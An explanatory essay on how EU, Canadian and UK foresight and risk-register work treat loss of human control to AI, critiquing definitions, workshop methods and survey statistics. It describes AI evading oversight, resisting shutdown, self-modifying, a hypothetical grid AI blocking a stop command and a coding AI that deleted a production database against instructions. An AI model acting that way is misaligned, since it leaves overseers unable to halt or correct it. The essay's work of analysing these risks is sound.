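# Loss of human control to AI as a risk category in government horizon scanning

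## What is horizon scanning, and what do officials mean by loss of human control?

Loss of human control to artificial intelligence (AI) is a risk category that government planners began to include in their studies of the future in the 2020s. Its meaning ranges from people no longer being able to direct or stop a particular AI system to people no longer deciding how the world runs. Officials have several names for it. Researchers at the European Commission filed it under "end of dominance of humans", the Canadian government's foresight office has an entry headed "Artificial intelligence runs wild", and British officials mostly write "loss of control", the usual term among AI researchers.

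Some of these exercises collect ideas about what could happen, while others estimate how likely an event is and how much harm it would do. So when a headline says that a government "warns" of AI taking over, the document it refers to may not estimate how likely that is.

### Foresight: what could happen

Governments call the work of exploring possible futures foresight, and it usually starts with horizon scanning. The UK Government Office for Science's *A brief guide to futures thinking and foresight*, following a 2013 review by Sir Jon Day, defines scanning as a systematic search through information for threats, risks, emerging issues and opportunities beyond the current parliamentary term. Scanners look for weak signals, meaning thin evidence of a development that could have an impact but is still at the margins of attention.

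Signals can then be developed into scenarios, which are descriptions of possible futures with no probability attached unless their writers state one. For example, the Joint Research Centre's *Risks on the Horizon* (2024) combines two signals, "radical transparency" and "public digital infrastructure", in a mock newspaper article from a future in which life has become radically transparent. Officials mostly use scenarios to test plans. The Government Analysis Function's *Horizon scanning and futures thinking tools for government analysts* describes how the Government Office for Science builds scenarios with departments, which can then ask whether their current policies would still work in those futures.

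In another workshop tool, the futures wheel, participants start with one imagined change and trace its successive effects. For example, if software took over the running of the national power grid, the grid company would need fewer control-room engineers. Some years later, hardly anyone would know how to restart the grid by hand, so a regulator who objected to the software would have no practical way to order it off. Each step is plausible, but the whole chain could be unlikely because every step has to happen. If each of the three effects had an even chance of following from the one before, the chain would have a one in eight chance of happening. The wheel is meant for finding such chains and doesn't include a calculation of their likelihood.

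The Government Office for Science's *The Futures Toolkit* (2024) distinguishes futures thinking from forecasting. Forecasting models project past trends forward on the assumption that the system will keep working the same way, so they become less reliable over long periods as the system changes. Futures thinking allows for that change. The toolkit illustrates this with a cone that widens with distance from the present. The line through the middle shows what happens if current trends continue, and the space around it represents the other plausible futures.

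The numbers in horizon scans usually come from expert surveys. In a Delphi survey, respondents see one another's answers and may revise their own. The Joint Research Centre ran one with 92 participants to grade the seriousness of its 40 risks. For Policy Horizons Canada's *Disruptions on the Horizon* (2024), around 500 people scored 35 possible disruptions from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact, and gave a date by which each might occur. Such scores measure opinion. A likelihood score of 4 means that the respondent thought the disruption more likely than one they scored 3, not that it has an 80% chance or any other specific probability. Agreement at the end of a Delphi survey is also hard to interpret, since respondents may have learned from each other or may just have moved towards the middle of the range.

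### Risk assessment: how likely and how bad

A risk register is an official list of risks that guides preparation for emergencies, and its compilers have to estimate the likelihood and impact of each risk. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of a larger National Security Risk Assessment, and the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains the method. Assessors first write a reasonable worst-case scenario for each risk, which is the worst plausible version after highly unlikely extremes are excluded. They then place it in one of five likelihood bands, which run from below 0.2% to above 25%. The band covers the next five years for accidents and natural hazards, but only two for malicious acts such as cyber attacks, because those threats change faster. Assessors also score impact from 1 to 5, based on the most severe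 consequences across seven dimensions, including human welfare, essential services and the economy. Panels of experts from inside and outside government challenge the results.

For example, assessors give a pandemic from an unknown pathogen a 5–25% likelihood and a catastrophic impact, assuming that up to half the population falls ill. They also rate a national power outage as catastrophic, but unlikely. People can dispute these figures and, over enough years, test them against experience, but a scenario with no probability gives them no comparable figure to check.

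To be this precise, the method needs an event with a beginning and an end, such as a blackout, which British officials call an acute risk. The gradual disappearance of people who know how to run the grid would be closer to what they call a chronic risk, a long-running challenge that does its harm slowly. The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) sets out 26 of these separately, and the register's guide gives the evolving impact of AI as one example. The Joint Research Centre presents foresight as a complement to risk assessment that can cover risks outside the scope of the usual methods. That is fair, since registers tend to leave out risks that nobody can score, but foresight can also let in almost anything that somebody can imagine.

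### Whose view is it?

Four bodies matter most here. The Joint Research Centre is the European Commission's science and knowledge service, and the EU Policy Lab is its foresight unit. Policy Horizons Canada is the Canadian government's centre of excellence in foresight, mandated to get decision-makers to think further ahead. The Government Office for Science advises British ministers and runs long-term foresight projects. The Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of the British government, publishes the National Risk Register.

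Of these products, only the register plainly states a government's own assessment. Foresight reports usually do not state government policy. The Joint Research Centre warns on its opening pages that the contents need not reflect the Commission's position, and describes its snapshots of the future as possible rather than likely. Policy Horizons Canada calls its futures plausible but "neither a forecast nor a commentary on current policies", and adds that they do not necessarily represent the government's views. Writing that "Canada expects AI to run wild" would therefore mistake a plausible future for a forecast and wrongly attribute it to the government. The disclaimers let officials write about outcomes that no minister has agreed to plan for.

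### From Bletchley to "loss of control"

The idea entered the shared language of governments in November 2023, when representatives of 28 countries, including the United States and China, and of the European Union agreed a declaration at a summit in Britain. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK Government, refers to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and to possible catastrophic harm, but does not use the phrase "loss of control". The summit countries then commissioned an international scientific report, which included a section on loss of control. In October 2025 the head of MI5, Britain's Security Service, spoke publicly of autonomous systems that might evade human oversight. When the House of Lords Library briefed peers for a debate on his remarks in January 2026, it applied the later term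 to the declaration, listing loss of control among the risks it had addressed.

### What counts as losing control

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which came out of Bletchley, was written by a panel of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It defines control as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt it when it acts in unwanted ways. It describes loss of control as a scenario in which one or more general-purpose AI systems (systems that can do many kinds of task) come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it.

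People could lose control of AI in two ways. In active loss of control, an AI system behaves in ways that undermine control, for instance by obscuring what it is doing or making itself hard to shut down. Somebody may have built or instructed it to do so, but the more common worry is misalignment, a tendency to act against the intentions of developers and users. In passive loss of control, people delegate important decisions to systems that are too opaque, complex or fast to oversee, or trust the systems so much that they stop checking. Competition encourages this, since a company or state that keeps a person in every decision may fall behind one that does not. The panel noted that the field had no standard terminology and that researchers had studied passive loss of control very little.

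A year later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) changed the wording to require that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". A disaster that people eventually stop at enormous expense now clearly qualifies, whereas the earlier phrase "no clear path" left this open to argument. The new edition also adds that, besides the capability to undermine control and a propensity to use it, a system needs a deployment environment that gives it the opportunity. The panel names energy grids among the critical environments. The most consequential change is a footnote that limits the section to active loss of control and refers readers to a section on human autonomy for scenarios similar to the passive kind. The panel's finding that experts disagree widely about likelihood therefore applies only to active loss of control.

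Other documents define loss of control differently. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps the older "no clear path" wording and explicitly includes passively ceding control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) presents the Bengio panel's definition alongside one from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The code's definition does not specify whether they must be unable to regain that ability. Read literally, it would cover a 2025 case in which an AI coding system wiped a company's production database after its user had told it to change nothing.

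Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, think this reading is too broad and propose degrees of loss of control instead. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to put a dollar figure on. They scored each scenario out of 100 for severity (how many people it harms, and how badly) and for persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt). The scale is logarithmic, with $1 of damage at 0 and $550 trillion at 100.

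The lowest grade, Deviation, covers harm that people can contain easily, up to about $1.4 billion, or 62 on the scale. That limit is a 2011 threshold adjusted for inflation. American homeland-security planners then counted a cyber attack on data as a national-level event if it cost $1 billion. Stix and colleagues do not treat Deviations, such as the wiped database, as loss of control. Bounded loss of control covers great damage that people can still contain, perhaps at great cost, and includes 8 of the 12 scenarios. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, and it includes the remaining 4 scenarios, all of them human extinction.

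The grades help distinguish a software accident from a catastrophe, but the measurements behind them are weaker than a two-axis chart suggests. Persistence was too hard to calculate precisely, so Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for both scores, which puts every scenario on the diagonal. The least costly of the 12 scenarios comes to $30 billion, and they infer from this that "loss of control" does not refer to small events. But it may be that people don't write scenarios about small events. A dollar scale is also poorly suited to measuring a transfer of power that destroys nothing. They exclude human disempowerment as too uncertain for their method.

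### One power grid, three ways to lose it

Suppose the AI system running the grid company's control room starts cutting off whole cities one night and blocks the engineers' stop command. The engineers need three days to disconnect its servers and restart the network by hand. During those three days the system is out of control in the ordinary sense, but it is far from dominant. It doesn't command the police or write laws, and people still decide everything else, including how to respond.

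Suppose instead that the system works well for years. The engineers approve its daily plan without reading it, and the last people who could run the grid by hand retire. Although nothing has gone wrong so far, nobody could take over if something did.

Or suppose the system does exactly what its owner tells it, and the owner uses it to decide which towns get electricity in a shortage and what they must do in return. The elected government objects, but it has no one who can run the grid without the software. Most people in the country have lost both electricity and political power, even though the system works as its owner intends.

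Applied to these cases, the definitions come apart:

| Definition | System blocks the stop command for three days | Engineers approve plans unread | Obedient system serves a domineering owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report* (2025) | Arguable: there was a path back, though hardly a clear one | Yes, as passive loss, once no clear path back remains | No, the owner has control |
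| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Yes, if the recovery was extremely costly | Outside the section on loss of control | No |
| *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* | Arguable, for the same reason as in 2025 | Yes, once no clear path back remains | No |
| EU code of practice | Yes | Only if people can no longer direct, modify or shut down the system | No |
| Stix and colleagues | Bounded, if the damage passes about $1.4 billion | Not until it causes damage with a price | No |

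The last column is the same in every row because each definition depends on whether people still have control, and the owner does. Dominance depends on which people, or which beings, have control. The Joint Research Centre chose that broader word for its cluster, which covers legal rights for animals and ecosystems as well as AI. Human dominance in this sense could shrink without any machine escaping human control.

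## How did the European Commission's foresight unit arrive at the "end of dominance of humans"?

The EU Policy Lab looked for risks of any kind, rather than AI in particular, by asking people to invent news from the future and discuss where it could lead. The discussion that led most clearly to a loss of human power started with a helmet for talking to animals. The possibility that AI surpasses people appears separately, in background text that the researchers wrote with the help of other literature.

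### From weak signals to invented news

The foresight unit drew on a scanning network that the EU institutions set up in 2021. More than 150 scanners send the network "signs of new", which *Explore the futures* (Muench, Asikainen and colleagues, 2026) describes as factual items from sources such as newspapers, scientific journals and social media. At monthly workshops, the scanners look for connections between the items. When several items seem to point to the same change, the scanners agree on a weak signal, and the EU Policy Lab then checks whether it is plausible. One signal brought together items on wearable devices, video links and virtual reality for pets and farm animals.

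For *Risks on the Horizon*, the Joint Research Centre took a set of these signals to professionals in disaster risk management, who worked in groups of four to six. Each group chose one long-term signal, and the coordinators handed it another at random. The group imagined a future in which both had come true, wrote a newspaper headline, picked a picture for it, and worked out how an enthusiast and an opponent would react. The researchers later turned the results into ten short news articles.

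The random draw explains some of the odder stories. One combines devices that shape dreams with financial services built into other products, so its characters run up debts in their sleep. Another combines mining on the Moon with a shortage of building sand and opens with the first shipment of lunar sand arriving in Egypt.

### From the stories to 40 risks

The participants then built a futures wheel around each story. Each chain in a wheel followed two rounds of effects and ended in a risk or an opportunity. More than 60 people produced ten wheels, with over 350 chains in total.

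The researchers reviewed the wheels to make sure each effect had a direct cause in the step before. They filled gaps and simplified the language, but tried to leave the participants' ideas unchanged. They also grouped the chains into 44 "potential future developments", such as "improved rights are granted to animals". They worked in groups of at least two to reduce bias.

Checking for a direct cause doesn't prevent chains on the same wheel from contradicting one another. In their guide to running these workshops, Muench and colleagues give an example from a wheel about radical transparency. Closer scrutiny of governments could increase trust, because governments have less to hide, or reduce it, because more scandals come out. Both effects can go on the wheel, so a risk's presence there doesn't make it more likely than its opposite.

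The guide also says another group could get different results from the same signal. It tells groups to keep the two effects they find most interesting in each of five fields (social, technological, environmental, economic and political) and develop those further. If the groups behind the 2024 study did something similar, dramatic effects had an advantage over dull ones from the first round.

The Joint Research Centre team turned the wheels into a list of risks using grounded theory, a method that the sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss set out in 1967. A researcher gives similar passages in the material a common label, which is called coding, and builds a theory from the labels instead of testing a hypothesis chosen in advance. The team treated each wheel as a case study and coded in two rounds. In the first, "open coding", they combined 135 mentions of risk into 40 risks. In the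 second, "theoretical coding", they grouped those risks into ten clusters and worked out which developments could lead to each cluster.

The resulting list of risks depends heavily on how broad the labels are. Suppose notes on three wheels read "animals sit in parliament", "people may no longer farm this land" and "machines make the decisions". A coder could label all three "loss of power by humans", or treat them as three different risks. A single label would shorten the list, but it would cover almost unrelated causes, and a policy that dealt with one of them would do nothing about the others.

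The team went back and forth between the stages, adding wheels and revising the risks until new wheels gave them no new insights. They then compared the result with published research, found no major gaps, and renamed some of the risks to reflect what they had read. They do not claim the list is complete.

Grounded theorists usually work from interviews or observations, so their categories describe things people have done or experienced, whereas these categories describe what people imagined. Careful coding can summarize those ideas fairly, but it doesn't make them more likely to come true. The published totals also don't show how many of the 135 mentions were coded as loss of power by humans, so it may have come up on most of the wheels or on only one.

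### From a helmet to a loss of human power

In the story about animals, a company called Anims SA launches the "humal" helmet in March 2054. It lets people talk with their pets, and the company sells almost 60 million. By December, 34 countries have approved a bill to abolish the slavery of animals and plants, and the United Nations is helping to draft a charter of non-human rights. The article ends with the suggestion that each species may need representation in democratic bodies. The other signal in the pair, artificial photosynthesis, makes fuel from sunlight, water and carbon, and appears in the story as a source of energy that harms no living thing.

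The study's text supports a chain with four steps:

1. People can talk to animals.
2. Lawmakers give animals legal rights comparable to human rights.
3. Animals gain political representation, which requires new forms of government.
4. Humans lose power and representation.

Stricter protection of natural habitats, another development from the same wheel, leads in a similar direction. It would leave people with less land for housing, fewer natural resources and fewer ways to travel.

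The researchers return to this in their conclusions, where they describe a trade-off between two of the risks they call existential. Giving nature rights could reduce environmental degradation, but it would make it harder to grow food and build houses, and so might reduce human power. They also list the recovery of ecosystems and the mitigation of climate change among the opportunities that could come with the end of human dominance. Those benefits fit a future in which people give up some of their power over nature, so the researchers were probably not thinking mainly of machines taking over.

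The chain starts from real events. Under the article, the researchers list present-day signs of the future it describes, including a debate in the British Parliament about whether lobsters have feelings. But the later steps are doubtful. Most people already believe that animals can suffer, and that hasn't led them to give animals seats in parliament. It isn't obvious that a conversation would change this. Humans would also make every decision along the way, and a parliament that gave seats to animals could presumably take them back, so the chain describes something closer to sharing power voluntarily than to losing control.

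### In defence of strange futures

The researchers admit that "some logic in the snapshots of the future is a stretch", and that participants sometimes struggled to combine two unrelated signals. They made the task difficult on purpose. People also have to deal with real crises they didn't choose. The researchers suspect that the exercise would have been less useful if the groups had picked signals that fit together more easily. They describe this part of the work as "art meets science", and the whole project as a pilot.

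This argument is persuasive as a defence of training. A civil protection official who has spent an afternoon on scenarios about lunar sand and sleeping debtors may adapt faster when something else unexpected happens, even if those scenarios never occur.

However, the study also produced a list of risks, which the Joint Research Centre (2024) announced as 40 risks that EU decision makers "should have on their radar". Somebody deciding what to watch needs to know why a risk is on the list. That depends partly on which signals the groups chose and which ones the coordinators gave them. If the coordinators had handed out different signals, some of the 40 risks would probably have been different. The researchers carried on until new wheels added nothing new, which is some reassurance, but only about more material of the same kind.

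### Three risks under one name

"End of dominance of humans" contains three risks: loss of power by humans, inefficient decision-making processes, and slow technological innovation. The researchers give five examples of developments that could lead to these risks, drawn from four of the ten stories.

| Development | Story | What it could lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Animals gain better rights | The helmet for talking to animals | Humans lose power and representation; it becomes harder to reach decisions |
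| Natural habitats gain better protection | The helmet for talking to animals | People have less land and fewer resources; shortages of raw materials slow innovation |
| More information becomes available | A world of radical transparency | Decision makers struggle to process all the relevant details |
| Democratic processes become virtual | Digital "second selves" | Technology biases decisions; people without digital skills are left out |
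| Research concentrates on green technology | Hackers erase environmental records | Innovation slows in other fields |

The three risks share some causes, which may be why they were grouped together. Rights for animals could reduce human power and make political agreement harder, while habitat protection could restrict people and slow innovation. But the outcomes have little in common, since a country could be slow to reach political agreement and produce few inventions while remaining entirely under human rule.

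Slow innovation fits especially badly with the worry about AI, because if technological progress slowed across the board, machines would surpass people later, or perhaps never. Slow innovation would fit better with the loss of EU leadership in green technology, which the researchers put in their cluster on the green transition.

The case for including inefficient decision-making is stronger. People who can't keep up with the information in front of them may hand their decisions to software, and the researchers mention that people might find it difficult to process so much information without AI. If people then stopped checking the software's decisions, they would be moving towards passive loss of control. But the researchers don't develop the idea this far. They mostly describe the result as slow or biased decisions, which are also a familiar problem in governments run entirely by people.

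The cluster's name therefore fits only one of its three risks. Of the three, the survey participants who later graded all 40 risks rated only loss of power by humans as existential.

### Where AI comes in

None of the twenty weak signals behind the stories is about AI surpassing people. They include fungi as a raw material, population decline, nuclear power, internet outages and Chinese narratives in international politics. The description of one signal, on complex emotions, does mention software that detects feelings in social media posts.

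The scanners may still have found signals about AI, since the groups chose from a prepared set and the study's appendix lists only the signals that made it into a story. Timing may also have played a part, because much of the scanning probably took place before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the public argument about AI that followed. The scanning newsletters that the study cites date from 2022 and 2023, and many of the signal descriptions refer to events in 2021 and 2022. The participants' backgrounds may have mattered too. They worked in disaster management, and the EU Policy Lab's *Unraveling the polycrisis with foresight and innovation* (2025) describes the people involved as "experts and non-experts alike". Neither that account nor the study mentions AI specialists at the workshops.

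Two of the finished stories involve machines making decisions for people. In one, set in the Austrian countryside, AI assembles farm buildings that can reinforce themselves against fire, flood and wind. An activist warns that decisions by autonomous systems could have unexpected effects on cattle and residents. In the other, people subscribe to a digital "second self" that learns from their old emails and acts on their behalf. One subscriber, Marcus Hiller, loses a wine estate worth $2.6 million in his divorce because his second self relies on an outdated dispute with his ex-wife. Campaigners then call for a slowdown until regulation catches up.

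Hiller's case is a small example of what can go wrong when people delegate a decision and stop checking it. A futures wheel could have extended this from one divorce to a society that leaves its important decisions to software, but according to the study's descriptions of the wheels, the discussions turned to other subjects. The farm story led to an unreliable internet, more local economies and fragmented research. The second-selves story led to virtual business, narrower social circles, dependence on imported materials and online democracy. The researchers wrote the final articles after the workshops, so some of the detail about machines may be theirs rather than the participants'.

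Only two of the 44 development descriptions mention AI by name, and both come from a story about population decline. In one, products increasingly contain AI and become more expensive. In the other, AI makes online shopping more pleasant, and older people without the skills to use it fall behind. The "singularity", a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence rapidly surpasses human intelligence, appears only in the story about longevity, as a reason some people expect to live forever. The descriptions condense more than 350 chains, so they may omit an occasional note about AI taking power, but no such idea was prominent enough to become its own development.

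The statement that AI could "shift power dynamics" if it surpassed human capabilities comes from the introduction to the cluster. Each cluster's introduction discusses the present, with references to published work, before the researchers turn to the results of the wheels. The part about the wheels mentions AI again as a possible source of hidden bias in decisions. The text links the loss of human power to animal rights.

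The introduction's references are also uneven. The sentence about AI surpassing people has no footnote of its own. The sentence before it, on AI's poor analytical thinking, cites a book on existential risk and an article by Lerner and Berg about "One Health", an approach that links the health of people, animals and the environment. That article seems to belong with the passage on animals and ecosystems a few lines earlier.

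For the growing calls to slow AI development, the researchers cite *Artificial intelligence and public innovations* by Koskimies and colleagues. It came out in 2022, before the best-known of those calls, a March 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause. For a list of threats that includes loss of control and autonomous weapons, they cite a 2023 article by Federspiel and colleagues in *BMJ Global Health*. Its title, *Threats by artificial intelligence to human health and human existence*, is at least close to the subject.

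The researchers added the risk of an AI takeover from outside the workshops, so the study is not evidence that a foresight exercise uncovered it. They had good reason to mention AI in a discussion of human power, and the fact that the workshops didn't raise the danger doesn't show that it is small.

### From power to control: the 2025 risk card

The risk's name began to change after publication. The announcement of 8 July 2024 called it "a loss of power of humans" and didn't mention AI. Ten days later, a Joint Research Centre blog post called it "the loss of human autonomy". Losing power is different from losing autonomy. If lawmakers reserved half of Europe for wildlife, people would have less power over the land but would still make their own decisions. They would lose autonomy if software made those decisions for them, even if they kept all the land.

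The researchers gave a fuller definition in January 2025, when they wrote a short card on each of the 40 risks for use in workshops. The Joint Research Centre's *Polycrisis Exploration Workshop* (2025), a reading pack for participants, defines loss of power by humans as less human oversight, agency and control in critical areas such as technology, energy, finance, healthcare, governance and security. The definition also includes "diminished access to land and other resources", which seems to be left over from the stories about nature.

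The card gives several possible causes, including shifts of power and wealth due to conflict and the need to restore the rights of nature and animals. Conflict, however, usually moves power from some people to others. The card lists job displacement, reduced control over automated systems and biased decision-making as current risks. It then describes a "darker scenario" in which AI begins to modify its own code and accelerates beyond human oversight and control. Self-modifying AI does not appear in the 2024 study, and the card gives no source, probability or date for it.

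AI has therefore moved from the background of this risk to near its centre, although the researchers did not publish any new workshop results to explain the change. The new definition is easier to apply to AI than the old name was, but it has no threshold. It would cover the grid engineers who approve the software's plans without reading them, since they exercise less oversight than before. It would also cover a bank that automates some of its lending, as well as an AI that nobody can stop. The survey participants who rated the risk as existential did so without this definition, and some of them found it hard to grade the risks with so little context.

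The cards belong to a workshop about "polycrisis", meaning several crises that happen at once and make one another worse. *Polycrisis Exploration Workshop* (Whyte, Trainauskiene and colleagues, 2025) is the guide for facilitators. Groups of six to eight people choose cards and place them on a chart according to how much each risk would affect their policy area and how much they know about the connection. They then choose three of the risks and imagine each as a full-blown crisis, perhaps 20 years from now, with at least three impacts. They look for impacts that feed back into one another, then discuss what policymakers could do today to prevent the crises. The guide states that the workshop is "not a prediction tool".

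Facilitators can steer groups towards high-impact risks that participants know little about, because these may be blind spots. Loss of power by humans is a natural candidate. When the EU Policy Lab launched the workshop in March 2025, it listed the risk among the "more surprising" ones. Looking for blind spots is sensible, but the chart puts risks that people have neglected in the same corner as risks too far-fetched for anyone to have learned much about.

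One group's report, *Polycrisis Exploration Workshop*, shows how much the participants decide for themselves. This group's subject was EU food security in 2035. Participants could write a new card if they thought something crucial was missing, and they debated where each card belonged on the chart. They then voted to narrow the little-known, high-impact risks to eight and merged the ones they considered too similar, which left two sets of three.

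The EU Policy Lab has also run the workshop three times at a summer school of the Commission's civil protection department. Its *One year on* (2025) reports that participants with different expertise produced widely different results, and treats this as one of the method's strengths. The variation is useful for collecting ideas but would be a serious problem for anyone who wanted to use the results to rank the risks.

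The exercise is still in use. Knowledge4Policy's *Polycrisis exploration workshop*, a Commission web page updated in May 2026, offers the same 40 risks and lets users add their own. The EU Policy Lab's *Polycrisis Exploration Tool*, a set of slides from June 2026, applies the workshop to crisis management in 2036. But every group starts with the same printed cards, so a 2026 group that picks out loss of power by humans has not come up with the risk independently.

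## Why did a survey rate loss of power by humans as existential?

Loss of power by humans counts as existential in the Joint Research Centre's study because the highest grade was the most common answer to two survey questions: how many people and generations the risk would affect, and how badly it would affect them. The researchers labelled that combination of grades existential. But on each question, only about half of the respondents chose the highest grade. The researchers didn't ask respondents how likely the risk was, and told them little more than its name.

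### A Delphi survey without rounds

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, developed the Delphi method in the late 1950s to combine expert opinions. In the original version, experts answer anonymously in several rounds, and the organisers send them a summary of the group's answers after each one. Because the experts never meet, they can learn from each other without having to contradict a famous professor or a boss, but the rounds can take months.

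The Joint Research Centre used real-time Delphi, a faster version of the Delphi method that Gordon and Pease introduced in *RT Delphi*. According to the Millennium Project, a futures research organisation, participants fill in an online questionnaire and see their own answers next to the group's results, which change with every new response. They can return and revise their answers as often as they like. Gordon (2007), in *Energy forecasts using a "Roundless" approach to running a Delphi study*, reported that an early application produced information roughly as rich as the conventional method does. However, Gordon was testing a method he had helped invent, and rich information is not necessarily accurate.

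Without rounds, participants see different group results depending on when they answer, as a reader points out in a comment on i2Insights' *Modifying the Delphi method with continuous real-time data analysis* (2026). If three of the first four respondents call a risk pan-generational, the widest grade of scope, the fifth sees a 75% majority made up of only three people. The ninetieth sees a figure based on far more answers. Early respondents can return and look again, but the Joint Research Centre does not report how many did so or how many changed an answer.

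Of the 92 people who took part, 68 answered every question. About 45% worked in the public sector, 28% in academia, 12% in the private sector and 14% in non-governmental or other organisations. About 62% had at least five years' experience dealing with risks. The researchers first tested the wording on people from different backgrounds, who thought aloud as they answered and put the questions into their own words. They then sent the survey to a broad range of experts, networks and organisations.

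The study doesn't say how many respondents knew much about AI, and a specialist in floods or food safety would count as experienced. National technology surveys average about 2,000 participants, according to *A critical evaluation of 42, large-scale, science and technology foresight Delphi surveys* (Belton, Cuhls and Wright, 2022), so the panel was also small by comparison. But those surveys contain up to about 450 items, and most Delphi surveys are much smaller. The missing information about expertise is a bigger problem than the size of the panel.

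### Bostrom's grid

The researchers took their two questions from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), sorts risks on a grid according to scope and severity. The Joint Research Centre's version has five grades of scope and three of severity:

| Question | Grades, from lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| Scope: whom does it affect? | Personal: one person |
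| | Local: a region or a distinct group |
| | Global: all or much of the human population |
| | Trans-generational: humanity for several generations |
| | Pan-generational: humanity over all or almost all generations |
| Severity: how badly? | Imperceptible: people barely notice |
| | Endurable: significant harm that doesn't completely ruin life |
| | Crushing: death or a completely ruined life |

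A fatal car crash, for example, is personal in scope and crushing in severity. The researchers called a risk globally catastrophic if its scope was at least global and its severity at least endurable. They called it existential if it was pan-generational and crushing. They classified each risk by the most common answer (the mode) to each question.

The label "globally catastrophic" is very broad. The researchers gave it to 29 of the 40 risks, apparently not counting the three they called existential, which would put 32 of the 40 in the top two categories. Price-fixing by cartels and slow technological innovation both count as globally catastrophic on this grid, because a harm that people can live with qualifies if it reaches most of the world.

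Respondents rated none of the 40 risks insignificant, which the researchers took as a sign that their method was robust. But the researchers also described the survey as "somewhat biased", because it asked participants to focus on risks that people perceive as catastrophic or existential. Participants who were already thinking about catastrophes may have been reluctant to rate a risk "imperceptible". The high ratings could reflect dangerous risks, a leading questionnaire or both.

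The researchers also dropped the word "permanent" from Bostrom's definition of crushing harm, which is death or a "permanent and drastic reduction of quality of life". On Bostrom's grid, a world tyranny that soon collapses is crushing but only global in scope, so it is not existential. Whether a loss of human power counts as existential therefore depends heavily on whether people could ever regain it.

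### What 53% and 50% add up to

In the survey, 53% of answers rated the scope of loss of power by humans as pan-generational, and 50% rated its severity as crushing. The study reports the two questions separately, so it is unclear how many people chose both ratings.

If 100 people answered both questions, 53 of them chose the top grade for scope, pan-generational, and 50 chose the top grade for severity, crushing. At least 3 people must have chosen both, because the two groups add up to 103. At most 50 could have chosen both, which would happen if everyone who chose crushing also chose pan-generational. In general, the overlap is at least the sum of the two percentages minus 100, and at most the smaller of the two.

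If people who chose pan-generational were no more likely than anyone else to choose crushing, about 27% of the panel (0.53 × 0.50) would have chosen both. In a panel of 92, that would be about 24 people.

The same calculation for all three of the risks that the researchers call existential gives:

| Risk | Pan-generational | Crushing | Both, at least | Both, if independent | Both, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
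| Environmental degradation | 68% | 80% | 48% | 54% | 68% |
| Loss of power by humans | 53% | 50% | 3% | 27% | 50% |
| Environmental disasters | 25% | 79% | 4% | 20% | 25% |

Nearly half of the respondents must have rated environmental degradation as existential, whereas the published figures for loss of human power are compatible with almost nobody rating it that way. That is unlikely, since a respondent who imagined machines ruling forever would probably have chosen both top grades. But one who imagined permanent legal rights for animals could easily have chosen pan-generational and endurable. The true figure for loss of human power is probably between a quarter and a half, but this estimate depends on a guess about what respondents had in mind.

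Each percentage also has a sampling error. For a share close to one half, the usual 95% margin is about 10 percentage points with 92 answers and 12 points with 68. The share who would choose pan-generational could therefore be from about 41% to 65%. This matters less for the label, because pan-generational only has to be the most common of the five answers.

The margin of error understates the uncertainty for two reasons. It assumes a random sample, but these respondents chose to answer a survey that reached them through professional networks, and there is no list of all risk experts to sample from. It also assumes that each person answered independently, but a Delphi survey is designed to show participants each other's answers.

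Even a little influence greatly widens the margin of error. If any two respondents' answers had a correlation of just 0.05, 92 answers would carry about as much information as 17 independent ones, and the margin would grow from 10 points to about 24. Nobody knows the actual correlation in this survey.

### A rating that breaks the rule

Environmental disasters should not be on the existential list under the researchers' own rule. The most common answer for their scope was trans-generational, at 48%, while only 25% chose pan-generational. The rule classes a trans-generational risk of crushing severity as globally catastrophic.

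The researchers did apply the rule to other risks with similar answers. For poverty, 49% chose trans-generational and 23% pan-generational, and the most common severity was crushing. They classified it as globally catastrophic. They did the same for armed conflict, which 71% of respondents considered crushing, and for civil war in the European Union. They may have used another criterion for environmental disasters, such as the very high share who called them crushing, but they don't mention one. The classification of environmental disasters may also be a mistake.

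The study contains other slips. It reports that every risk received at least a local scope, but its most common answer for authoritarianism is personal, at 43%. Its three severity figures for poverty add up to 103%, more than rounding can explain.

Loss of power by humans still counts as existential because it meets the published rule on both questions. But only two risks meet that rule, not the three reported in the study, which is a good reason not to draw strong conclusions from a difference of a few percentage points.

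### Machines, animals or something else?

The researchers gave respondents little context for each risk to avoid steering them towards a particular version of it, but say they could add more in a future survey. A name may be enough for a familiar risk such as unemployment, but "loss of power by humans" could call to mind killer robots, a parliament with seats for animals, or a vague feeling that technology has gone too far.

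The published percentages can't distinguish between these interpretations. Suppose half of the respondents thought of machines taking over and all chose pan-generational and crushing, while the other half thought of animal rights and chose local and endurable. Each top grade would get 50%, which is very close to the actual result. Everyone who considered AI would then have rated a takeover as existential, and the survey would have understated their alarm. The same percentages could also come from people who barely thought about AI.

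Respondents commented on at least two ways humans could lose power, to machines and through rights granted to nature and animals. According to the study's summary, they thought the risk could be managed, depending on how it evolved. Machines could be deactivated, for example, and because people would have created any rights for nature and animals, they could limit the negative effects. The summary doesn't give the number of respondents who made these points.

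The comment about switching off the machines makes more sense as a doubt about whether humans would lose power than as a claim about how long the loss would last. People who can still switch the machines off have not lost power over them. A loss that people could end this way would hardly last for all generations, so the second reading is hard to reconcile with the existential rating. The off switch would no longer help much if the machines had found a way to prevent its use, or if people had come to depend on them for electricity and food. The survey had no question about likelihood, so respondents put their doubt in the comments.

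### What would have to end?

The study's glossary defines an existential risk as one "threatening the premature end of intelligent life originating from Earth". This is only the first half of Bostrom's definition, which also covers the permanent and drastic destruction of that life's potential for desirable future development.

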